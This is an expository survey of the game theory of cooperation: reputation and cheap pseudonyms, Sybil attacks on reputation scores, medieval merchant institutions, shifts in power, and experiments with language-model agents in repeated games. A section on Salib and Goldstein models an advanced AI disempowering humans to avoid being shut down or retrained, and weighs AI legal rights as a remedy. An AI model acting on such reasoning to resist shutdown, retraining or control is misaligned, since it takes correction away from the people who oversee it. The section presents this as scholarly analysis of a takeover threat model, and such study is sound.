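Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray showed in 1996 that unconditional defectors can also help sustain cooperation, because they make it risky to look for a new partner. In the running example with δ = 0.95, strategic players can cooperate from the first meeting if between about 56% and 94% of those looking for partners always defect. With fewer defectors, strategic players do better by cheating and moving on, while with more, cooperating with a stranger is too risky. These shares are less extreme than they seem, because cooperative players soon pair off and leave mostly defectors looking for partners.

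Anything that makes people without a regular exchange partner better off can undermine cooperation. Rachel Kranton argued in 1996 that growing markets can do this by giving people an alternative to long-term exchange.

### Starting again under a new name

When a relationship ends in this model, both partners lose their history. By contrast, a cheat who changes names loses only its own history, and the victim can take a good record to the next match. Honest players can therefore benefit from treating newcomers and established players differently.

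Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with the payoffs of the running example. Players meet at random and can see everything a player has done under their current name and what that player's partners did. New names are free. In each round, a share 1 − δ of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

If players cannot change names, everyone can cooperate at any δ of at least 1/2 by defecting only on those who broke the rules in the previous round. If they can change names freely, this rule fails because a player can cheat in every round and return each time as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to defect on everyone forever once anybody cheats, since a new name offers no protection. But this threat is as fragile as contagion, and Friedman and Resnick expect that on the internet somebody would trigger it for fun.

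Under one proposal, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Whether dues apply in a given round depends on a random signal that everyone sees. Players who break the rules, even by accident, give up their name and start again.

In a large population where each player has a 95% chance of staying in the game after each round (δ = 0.95), newcomers have to pay dues in about 54% of rounds. On average, a newcomer then earns about 1.05 less in its first round than an established player. A cheat has a 95% chance of staying to suffer this loss, so the expected loss exactly cancels the gain of 1 from cheating. The average payoff in the population is 2δ/(1 + δ), or about 0.97.

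Dues waste less than waiting because the established player receives part of what the newcomer gives up, whereas nobody gains when both defect.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with rare mistakes and δ above 0.7, no equilibrium can do significantly better than one in which newcomers let established players exploit them. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to deter them from cheating, and letting them exploit newcomers is the most efficient way to create that gap. Newcomers would do better if they were exploited only after a round in which somebody had cheated. But in a large population, somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round, so newcomers would almost always be exploited anyway. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can easily take new names.

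In practice, dues take many forms. Early eBay sellers shipped immediately to established buyers but waited for a newcomer's check to clear. In an online forum for trading cards from the game *Magic*, traders without a reputation had to send their cards first. Distrust can also do more damage than it does in the model. After a girl posed as the mother of a premature baby in an online support group of about 400 parents, the group began to check people's stories, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

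A community could charge an entry fee instead. Unlike dues, the fee wastes nothing if the community returns the money to its members. But it works badly when members differ in wealth. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, members stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters 100 times as much to the poor as to the rich. The fee must be about 111 to stop rich members from cheating and rejoining, but a poor member gains only about 10 from an entire membership, so would not join.

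Another solution is to let people prove that they cannot start again under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick describe an intermediary that issues each person at most one special identifier per community. Members cooperate with holders of this identifier as long as those holders behave, and defect on everyone else, so everybody chooses to have one. The identifier need not reveal the holder's real name, and a cryptographic technique called a blind signature can reduce how much the holder must trust the intermediary. But someone still has to check that two applicants are not the same person, and AI agents raise a different form of this problem.

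### Inventing supporters

Someone who can create one new identity can usually create many. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large network can rule out the attack only under unrealistic assumptions about each participant's resources. The attacker's extra identities, known as Sybils, can praise each other and their creator.

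In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman worked out which ways of calculating reputations can resist praise from Sybils, the fake identities an attacker creates. They started with a network where each link shows how much one member trusts another. Lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, distinguish two tests. A system is value-sybilproof if creating Sybils never raises an attacker's score, and rank-sybilproof if it never improves the attacker's position relative to others.

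No symmetric system is rank-sybilproof. A symmetric system scores members only by the pattern of links between them, regardless of who they are. An attacker can therefore copy the whole community's pattern of trust using false identities, and give one of them the place of the most respected member. Since the copy has the same links as the original, the system must give that false identity the same score as the most respected member. The result holds even if the attacker can add only one identity. It applies to PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

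A system can avoid this result by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the person who wants to know whom to trust. Suppose an observer trusts Ann at a level of 3 and Bob at 2, and Ann trusts Bob at 2. The max-flow method scores each person by the most trust that can flow to them from the observer, where each link can carry no more than its trust level. Ann's score is 3, and Bob's is 4 because he receives 2 directly and 2 through Ann. If Ann creates Sybils, all the trust that reaches them must pass through her, so none can score above 3. Karlan and colleagues' model sets the limit on informal loans in the same way, using the maximum flow between two people.

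Ann can still improve her rank by withdrawing her trust in Bob, which lowers his score to 2 and puts her above him. Max-flow is therefore value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof. A method called PathRank is both, because it counts only the best single chain of trust from the observer to each person. A chain that reaches Bob through Ann cannot be better than the part that ends with her. If Bob ranks above Ann, his best chain must therefore avoid her, so she cannot lower his score.

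These tests consider one identity at a time, although an attacker can use all of its Sybils. Ann could claim that 100 Sybils had each done as much for her as she did for the observer. Under max-flow, each would have a score of 3, and each could ask for favors on the strength of it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore compare the total an attacker can gain through all its identities with what it has actually contributed. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio can grow without limit, and max-flow is vulnerable to such attacks. (They also describe max-flow as rank-sybilproof, which Ann's withdrawal of trust contradicts.)

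In 2011, Sven Seuken and David Parkes argued that such attacks are unavoidable in any system with three reasonable properties: it rewards every contribution, ignores members with no links, and does not depend on members' names. Stannat and colleagues found that the proof failed to count the honest work the attacker had done first, and they report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. When this work is counted, the general result no longer holds, but Stannat and colleagues prove that attacks are still unavoidable in systems that respond too readily to additional reports.

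Limits on scores don't necessarily limit how much an attacker can take. Scores in a personalised version of PageRank cannot exceed 1, but an attacker can add one Sybil and create links with very large weights in both directions between the Sybil and its own account. PageRank follows links at random, so much of the score that reaches this pair stays there. The attacker can use that score to obtain far more work than it contributed.

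Some designers therefore try to limit the damage instead of preventing every attack. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) aim to bound what an attacker can gain from Sybils. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. Under this protocol, the harm from each malicious user does not depend on the size of the community. It also grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user, so the loss per interaction becomes small in an active community. The guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

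All of these methods need to start from at least one honest member. An agent that has not dealt with any trusted member has no score and must earn one by contributing, as newcomers do when they pay dues.

### False and missing reports

Even when every member has only one identity, somebody has to report what happened. A buyer who will never meet the seller again gains nothing by warning others, and may get a bad rating in return if the seller can leave one. Friedman and Resnick noted that early eBay users seemed reluctant to leave negative feedback for this reason, although the company's founder urged them to leave it. One buyer reported that after a mix-up a seller sent him more than he had paid and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

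Wolitzky reports that Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found strong evidence of retaliatory ratings in eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, and sellers often rated a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008, eBay changed its rules so that, in effect, only sellers receive ratings that can hurt them. This leaves buyers free to complain, and it suits a market in which the buyer usually pays first and has less opportunity to cheat. Where both sides can do harm, a platform can instead keep the two ratings secret until both sides have submitted them.

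Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl reported in 2016 that buyers became more satisfied after the change, while sellers left the market no faster than before. This suggests that satisfaction rose because existing sellers took more care, not because bad sellers dropped out.

Protection from retaliation does not give people a reason to report. Paying them to agree with other raters would encourage false reports, as a calculation based on an example from Loiseau shows. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and a good product satisfies 85% of its buyers while a poor one satisfies 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so a buyer paid for agreement will report satisfaction.

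The peer-prediction method corrects for this by treating each report as a forecast of another buyer's report, using the probabilities above. Reporting satisfaction counts as a 71% forecast that the other buyer will report satisfaction, and reporting a bad experience counts as a 54% forecast. The platform then pays raters for the accuracy of their forecasts, for example 1 minus the squared error. A dissatisfied buyer who believes the chance is 54% loses about 0.03 on average by reporting satisfaction, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. But everybody reporting satisfaction whatever happened is also an equilibrium, so the payments do not guarantee honest reports. The platform must also know the probabilities.

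### How much ratings are worth

Paul Resnick and colleagues measured the value of a good record in a field experiment published in 2006. An established eBay seller offered matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his established name. In a smaller comparison among the new names, one or two negative ratings did not reduce what buyers paid. The seller would therefore lose something valuable by abandoning his long record, but would lose little by replacing a new name that had a few bad ratings.

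Agents also have a reason to fake a valuable record. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022) followed products on Amazon whose sellers recruited fake reviewers through private Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly, and the manipulation substantially increased sales. After the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of the products were low quality.

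Honest raters can also make ratings less informative. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden (2022) found that ratings in an online labor market rose over the years by more than better work could explain. They attribute this to employers' reluctance to harm the workers they rate. As high ratings become normal, a merely good rating harms a worker more, so the next employer faces more pressure to give the top score. The prospect of a bad rating discourages poor work only if employers are willing to give one.

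### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who operated around the Mediterranean in the 11th century, had to trust agents in distant ports with their goods. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. In articles from 1989 and 1993, Avner Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired each other as agents, shared news about those agents, and collectively refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

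His model explains why a merchant would join such a boycott without any desire to punish. An honest agent who loses a position can expect other members to hire him, and he would lose that prospect by cheating. A known cheat has no such prospect, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest and therefore prefers to hire somebody else.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012, arguing that the letters provide little evidence of collective boycotts by a closed coalition, and that the traders used courts and formal contracts as well as personal ties. Greif replied the same year that they had misinterpreted the documents, and that courts were of limited use in supervising agents abroad. Both sides agree that reputation mattered to the traders, but they disagree about whether the whole group enforced it and how far it depended on the law.

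The model does not depend on this dispute, but the dispute affects how much evidence there is that groups of equals have made such a system work. Even on Greif's account, the traders had an advantage over users of an online market, because a merchant could not easily abandon his family name and rejoin the group as a stranger.

### Judges without the power to punish

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked in 1990 how merchants at medieval fairs could trust strangers from other towns. In their model, a private judge keeps records but cannot seize anyone's goods. Each trade proceeds as follows:

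1. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment, and refuses honest trade with anyone who does.
2. A merchant who is cheated can appeal, but only if he made this inquiry.
3. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages. If the cheat refuses, the judge records an unpaid judgment, and future partners will hear of it.

Suppose δ = 0.9 in the running example, an inquiry costs 0.1, and damages are 2. An agent who cheats then gains 1 but is ordered to pay 2. Paying is better for the cheat than refusing, which would forfeit future trade worth 8.1. The victim has a reason to appeal as long as doing so costs less than 2.

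These rules give merchants a reason to pay for information and to report offenses. Without the second rule, merchants would not pay for an inquiry if they expected everyone to be honest, and the threat of exclusion would disappear. The judge needs to remember only unpaid judgments, not every trade. But the judge must earn enough from honest service to resist taking bribes or threatening merchants with false verdicts.

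Historians dispute how well the model fits the fairs of Champagne, its best-known example. In another 2012 article, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that public authorities, above all the counts of Champagne, ran and enforced the system of justice there. Such rulers could protect merchants from each other but also rob them, a danger that theories of merchant guilds address.

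## What changes when one agent dominates the others

Retaliation, ostracism and bad records all work by withdrawing cooperation from a cheat. A medieval ruler who seized a foreign merchant's goods had little to fear from this, because he kept the goods and could tax other merchants. The same is true of any agent that can secure more by force than by cooperating. Its minmax payoff is higher than what it earns by cooperating, so it has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is.

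### When attacking pays more than cooperating

The following extension of the running example is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published model. Suppose a player that defects has a chance p of disabling its partner for good. If it succeeds, it earns w per round from then on, for example by taking the help its partner used to give. If it fails, both players defect forever and earn 0. Cooperating is at least as good as attacking if

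1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δpw.

The first term on the right is the payoff in the round of the attack, and the second is the expected payoff afterwards. With g = 1, w = 2 and δ = 0.9, p must be at most 0.44. This limit rises to 0.495 at δ = 0.99 but never exceeds 0.5. A more patient agent usually has more to lose if cooperation ends, but here it also places more value on the gains from a successful attack.

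The power to destroy a partner does not by itself make an agent dominant. A disabled partner may produce less than a willing one. If this lowers w to 0.8, even an attack that is certain to succeed is no better for the attacker than continued cooperation when δ is at least 0.83.

A weaker player can also prevent an attack by accepting worse terms. In the unequal equilibrium described earlier, the stronger player would help in only 60% of rounds and average 1.4. If very patient, it would then have no reason to attack unless p exceeds 0.7. Such concessions can raise its average to 1.5 at most, so they stop working when p exceeds 0.75.

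### Why a rising agent cannot promise restraint

Fighting usually destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, which gives both a reason to settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to a risky and destructive war. But a settlement may depend on promises that one side will later want to break. Fearon attributes preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger, to this problem rather than to the growth in power alone.

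For example, suppose A and B share benefits worth 1 per round, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. A fight would destroy 20% of all later benefits and give the winner the rest. A has a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.56 per round to A. From the next round on, A's chance of winning will be 30%, and fighting will be worth 0.24 per round.

B would promise A 0.56 in every round to avoid a fight now. But once B is stronger, it has no reason to give A more than 0.24. Even if B hands over everything in the current round, A can expect an average of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.32. A therefore fights while it still has the advantage. If A's chance of winning fell from 70% to 30% in seven equal steps, B could compensate A for each step out of that round's benefits and avoid a fight.

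Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power also explain why a side that gains from striking first attacks preemptively, and why parties fight over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) measures each party's power by its minmax payoff and gives a general condition under which such shifts make every equilibrium wasteful.

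An agent that comes to dominate the others built its good reputation while they could still punish it, so that reputation is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't.

It is less clear how often this mechanism operates. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that economic shifts between states are very rarely large and rapid enough to cause a war this way.

### Coalitions of the weak

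Weaker agents can sometimes restore deterrence by acting together. In the attack example with δ = 0.9 and w = 2, an agent with p = 0.8 gets 1.64 by attacking a weaker agent and 1 by cooperating. If it also earns 1 per round from a third agent, who will stop cooperating if it attacks the other, peace is worth 2 and an attack only 1.74. But if the strong agent can attack both at once with the same chance of success against each, it gets 3.28. The coalition then has to make attacks less likely to succeed, for example by pooling its defenses.

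Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that medieval merchant guilds helped traders deter abuse by rulers. Their argument depends on a ruler losing much more when all the merchants leave than when one does. For example, 100 merchants might bring a ruler 200 per round in taxes, while losing any one of them would cost him only 0.1 per round, because the others would take over most of that merchant's trade. Robbing a merchant gains him 5. At δ = 0.9, the victim's departure costs the ruler 0.9 in total, which does not deter him. If all 100 leave, he loses 1,800, far more than the 500 he could gain by robbing everyone.

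The ruler can try to break a boycott by offering one merchant a separate deal. When nobody else is trading, the first merchant to return might bring him almost 4 per round. Losing that merchant again would cost the ruler about 35, so his promise of protection is credible and the merchant has good reason to accept it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast concluded that merchants needed both a way to spread news of a ruler's misconduct and an organisation that could punish members who ignored a boycott.

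The German Hansa, a league of trading towns, boycotted Bruges in 1358 and threatened to expel any member that disobeyed. Bruges offered privileges to Kampen and Cologne. Kampen, which did not belong to the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. The boycott ended in 1360 on terms that suited the Hansa.

Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this view of guilds in 2011, arguing that rulers often protected merchants who had no guild, and that guilds mainly secured monopolies and shared the profits with rulers. The two views are partly compatible, since an organisation that can enforce a boycott can also use its power to keep out competitors.

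A ruler can also rob one group and share the proceeds with another. Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can prevent this only if they agree on which abuses they will all resist, including abuses that harm only some of them.

### Can a dominant agent supply order?

Hegemonic stability theory holds that cooperation may need a dominant party. In 1973, the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain could no longer keep its markets open and lend in a crisis, and the United States was not yet willing to do so.

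A large agent may gain enough from order to maintain it alone. Suppose maintaining order uses 10 units of resources per round and is worth 12 units to the largest agent and 4 to each of three others. The largest agent maintains order, and the others benefit without contributing. If the largest agent's benefit falls to 8, it will no longer maintain order alone.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that cooperation need not end at this point. In the example, order is still worth 20 to the four agents together, twice what it costs. The smaller agents now have a reason to contribute because the largest will no longer pay without them, so the largest agent's decline may increase cooperation. Snidal also questioned whether dominance benefits the weak. A state strong enough to provide order alone may also be strong enough to make others pay more than the order is worth to them.

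Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepts that a dominant state can make it easier to set up international institutions, but argues that other states can keep them going after the dominant state declines. Institutions let states see who has kept agreements, make new agreements easier to negotiate, and link issues so that cheating on one endangers cooperation on others. States may therefore maintain an existing institution even if they could not have created it.

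History offers little basis for choosing between these views, because the debate relies mainly on two cases: Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945.

In a 2020 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky asked when a society should leave punishment to specialised enforcers, such as police, instead of having everyone withdraw cooperation from an offender. In their model, punishing someone lowers an enforcer's own payoff, and enforcers do it only because other people will stop cooperating with them if they don't.

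If enforcers have sufficiently effective means of punishment, it is best for them alone to punish ordinary offenders, while the community disciplines the enforcers. Having the community punish ordinary offenders too would be counterproductive. For example, suppose an enforcer receives 0.5 per round from a cooperative community. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, this future income is worth 4.5, so the enforcer will give up as much as that to punish an offender. If the community stopped cooperating in response to the offense itself, the enforcer would have no future income to protect and would not punish anyone. When enforcers are ineffective, community punishment works better.

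Strong agents can therefore maintain order in this model, but only because they depend on income that others can withhold. An enforcer who could take that income by force would not be constrained by the threat of losing it. Wolitzky describes research connecting informal cooperation with formal enforcement as still at an early stage.

### Experiments with unequal players

Inequality can also undermine reciprocity when nobody can use force. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied players who receive a fixed endowment each round and choose how much to put into a common pool. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and splits the total equally.

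Let e be a player's endowment and r its productivity. With two players, full cooperation is possible only if each player i and partner j satisfy

δrⱼeⱼ/2 ≥ (1 − rᵢ/2)eᵢ.

The left side is what the partner's contribution is worth to player i, discounted by one round. The right side is what player i gives up by contributing its own endowment.

If both productivities are 1.6 and one player holds 80 of a total endowment of 100, that player loses 16 by contributing its 80 and gets 16 from its partner's contribution of 20, so it gains nothing from cooperating at any δ. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a limit on the share one player can hold before cooperation fails.

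They tested five combinations of endowments and productivities. The table's last column shows the minimum δ for full cooperation, calculated from the condition above.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
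| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | None |

Some inequality can help sustain cooperation. When two players' productivities are 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain if the more productive player has about 69% of the endowment. The less productive player is more tempted to keep its money, and a smaller endowment leaves it with less to keep.

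Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs completed the experiment. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and from the 20th on, each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. Of the five treatments, aligned inequality produced the largest surplus, while cooperation quickly broke down under misaligned inequality.

The players' standard of fairness also seemed to depend on the type of inequality. Under aligned inequality, most richer players contributed the same share of their endowment as their partners, which meant giving up to three times as much money. Under misaligned inequality, richer players often matched only the amount their partners gave.

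The experiment varied how much players had at stake, not their ability to harm each other. It shows that unequal partners can cooperate, but does not test whether they would still cooperate if one could take the other's endowment.

### Humans and advanced AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply game theory to relations between humans and future AI systems whose goals humans do not share. Under current law, companies own their AI systems and may shut them down or retrain them. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to disempower humans before they could shut it down or retrain it, and humans would have a reason to do either before it could disempower them.

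In their model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. Both get 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5 on the scale used here. The usual threat of retaliation in later rounds does not help, because each side attacks to disable the other permanently. Legal penalties do not help either, since an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little more to lose.

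Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs a right to protection from the worst treatment, such as deletion. In their example, an AI with this right gets 1,500 if it accepts human control, more than the 1,000 it would get from a conflict. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But this solution is fragile. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to give the AI 1,000 and humans 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the right later, or attack early because they expect the AI to become stronger.

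Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for medical research. Each exchange benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more exchanges could make peace worth more than victory. In the attack example above, if trade raises each side's payoff from cooperation to 1.6 while w stays at 2, the highest p at which a very patient player keeps the peace rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

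Even with trade, peace would not be guaranteed. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects cooperation, but to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights could also help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to AIs of intermediate power, which could threaten humanity but would risk heavy losses in a conflict. An AI that could win with almost no losses would need another reason to keep the peace. They argue that even an AI better than humans at every task could gain from trade, because humans could do its less valuable work and leave it free to do the more valuable work. They concede that trade would not benefit the AI if humans used up something it needs, such as energy, that is worth more to it than their work.

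A more serious objection is that trade could make an AI rich enough to become dominant. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the proposal, concedes that granting legal rights to AIs that show signs of misaligned goals appears risky. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make a conflict more destructive. They would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, require them to report how they use their computing power, and deny them rights to privacy and unrestricted copying.

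Salib and Goldstein also reply that in their model conflict is practically certain if AIs have no rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it. This assumes that humans and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If humans and AIs could coexist without these rights, granting them might create a new danger.

Gains from trade do not remove the problem of shifting power if humans expect an AI to outgrow its need for them. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade solves the problem because both sides benefit from continued exchange, but humans in this position cannot count on those future benefits. They have the same reason as a declining state to act before the other side grows stronger.

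The model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein justify grouping the AIs this way by noting that copies with identical goals might act as one. If AIs had different goals and similar power, humans and some of the AIs could join forces against any AI that attacked. As with the merchants, the coalition's survival would depend on its members refusing separate offers from the attacker.

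## How AI agents behave in repeated games and reputation systems

Researchers have tested several of these mechanisms on AI agents. Most recent experiments use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models receive the rules and the history of play as text and reply with a move. Other experiments train simpler programs that start with no knowledge of the game and learn from their payoffs.

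### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers immediately. All six date from 2024 or 2025. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four games:

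- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs of the running example, with 1 added to each.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to put 1 into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own contribution.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
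- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the models kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds, and were told that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each model saw a record of its partner's recent matches. The simpler record showed both sides' moves in those matches. The richer one also showed earlier matches played by the partner's past opponents, and by those opponents' own opponents. Both are second-order records because they show what a player's partners did.

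A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so no partner can exploit a player who delegates. A contract sets payments that depend on the players' moves, and takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If a defector must pay its partner 2, for example, cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does. The models themselves designed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

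The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, calculated from their average payoffs. 0% is the average payoff when everyone defects, and 100% is the average payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
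| Reputation, simpler record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, richer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

In single rounds without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but only about a fifth of those in the public goods game. The models were told to maximise points, and defecting was the correct way to do that, so this result doesn't show that they would cheat when given a different goal.

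Contracts and mediation worked best, but both need something outside the game to enforce the payments or carry out the mediator's moves. Of the mechanisms that agents can operate without an enforcer, repetition was by far the most effective. Repetition was much weaker in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

### Why records did so little

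The equilibrium conditions do not explain why reputation was so much weaker than repetition. Tewolde and colleagues prove that three rounds of history and a continuation probability of 0.8 are enough for a cooperative Nash equilibrium with either record. Their proof for such short histories does not show that threats to punish defection are credible, but the models did not even reward good records much.

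The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Only first-round partners lack a history, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round.

The models could use records when they had nothing to gain by cheating. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, average payoffs rose from 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism to 4.96 with the simpler record.

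Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their moves. The most common was maximising their own payoff. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended. Reciprocating a partner's cooperation or defection was a reason in some repeated games, mainly for Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini, but not under reputation. These classifications are only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not determine its move.

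The richer record led to worse results in all four games, even though it contains everything in the simpler record and a player could ignore the rest. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. In another test on the prisoner's dilemma, showing two rounds of history instead of three raised the score from 41% to 49% with the simpler record and from 36% to 54% with the richer one. But showing four rounds instead of three did not lower the score.

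The continuation probability had a stranger effect. The next table gives scores for the prisoner's dilemma, again in percent.

| Continuation probability | Repetition | Simpler record | Richer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86 | 54 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 32 | 41 |

With the simpler record, scores fell steadily as the future became more important, even though this should make cooperation more attractive. With the richer record, the lowest score was at 0.8. There is no obvious reason for the steady decline, since all three values are high enough for cooperation to be risk dominant between fixed partners.

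The scoring method may explain part of this result. The researchers had the models play a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight, in line with the continuation probability. The first round therefore makes up about 30% of the score when that probability is 0.7, but little more than 10% when it is 0.9. If models cooperate most in the first round, a lower continuation probability raises their score even if they behave the same way. Each result is also based on only three runs.

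### Selection for higher payoffs

Users who can choose between models will tend to switch to those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 7% to 2% as the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared. With repetition, the score rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediation and contracts it rose to about 100%.

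Selection favored cooperation under these mechanisms because models that could establish cooperation with each other earned more than others. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, the reasoning version of Gemini ended up earning 5, the payoff from full cooperation, while GPT-4o would have earned 2.9 in the same population.

The simulation changes how common each model is but keeps its behavior fixed, so it cannot show what would happen if developers trained a new model to exploit the survivors. It also leaves out reputation, because the calculation needs a payoff for each combination of models, and when partners change and reputation matters, a model's payoff depends on the whole mix of partners. It is unknown whether selection would also rescue cooperation between strangers.

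### Gossip among language models

In one experiment, language models cooperated with strangers much more often when they could comment publicly on each other. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. Agents played a donation game, alternating between donor and recipient and never meeting the same partner twice. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. In a comparison treatment without messages, only the recipient learned what the donor had done, so a self-interested donor had no reason to help.

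The researchers set δ at 0.99 and told the agents that the game had no fixed end. The table shows how often donors helped, in percent.

| Model | Type, according to the study | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0 | 100 |
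| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 69 |

The three lowest figures with gossip varied widely across the five runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

Conditions favored cooperation more in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues than in the one by Tewolde and colleagues. The reported payoffs imply that b exceeded c by 4 (for example, b = 5 and c = 1), and future payoffs counted for much more because δ was 0.99 rather than 0.8. When Zhu and colleagues varied δ, cooperation generally rose with it, as theory predicts, especially in reasoning models.

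The wording of the messages seems to matter too. When the researchers replaced them with a single digit, 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

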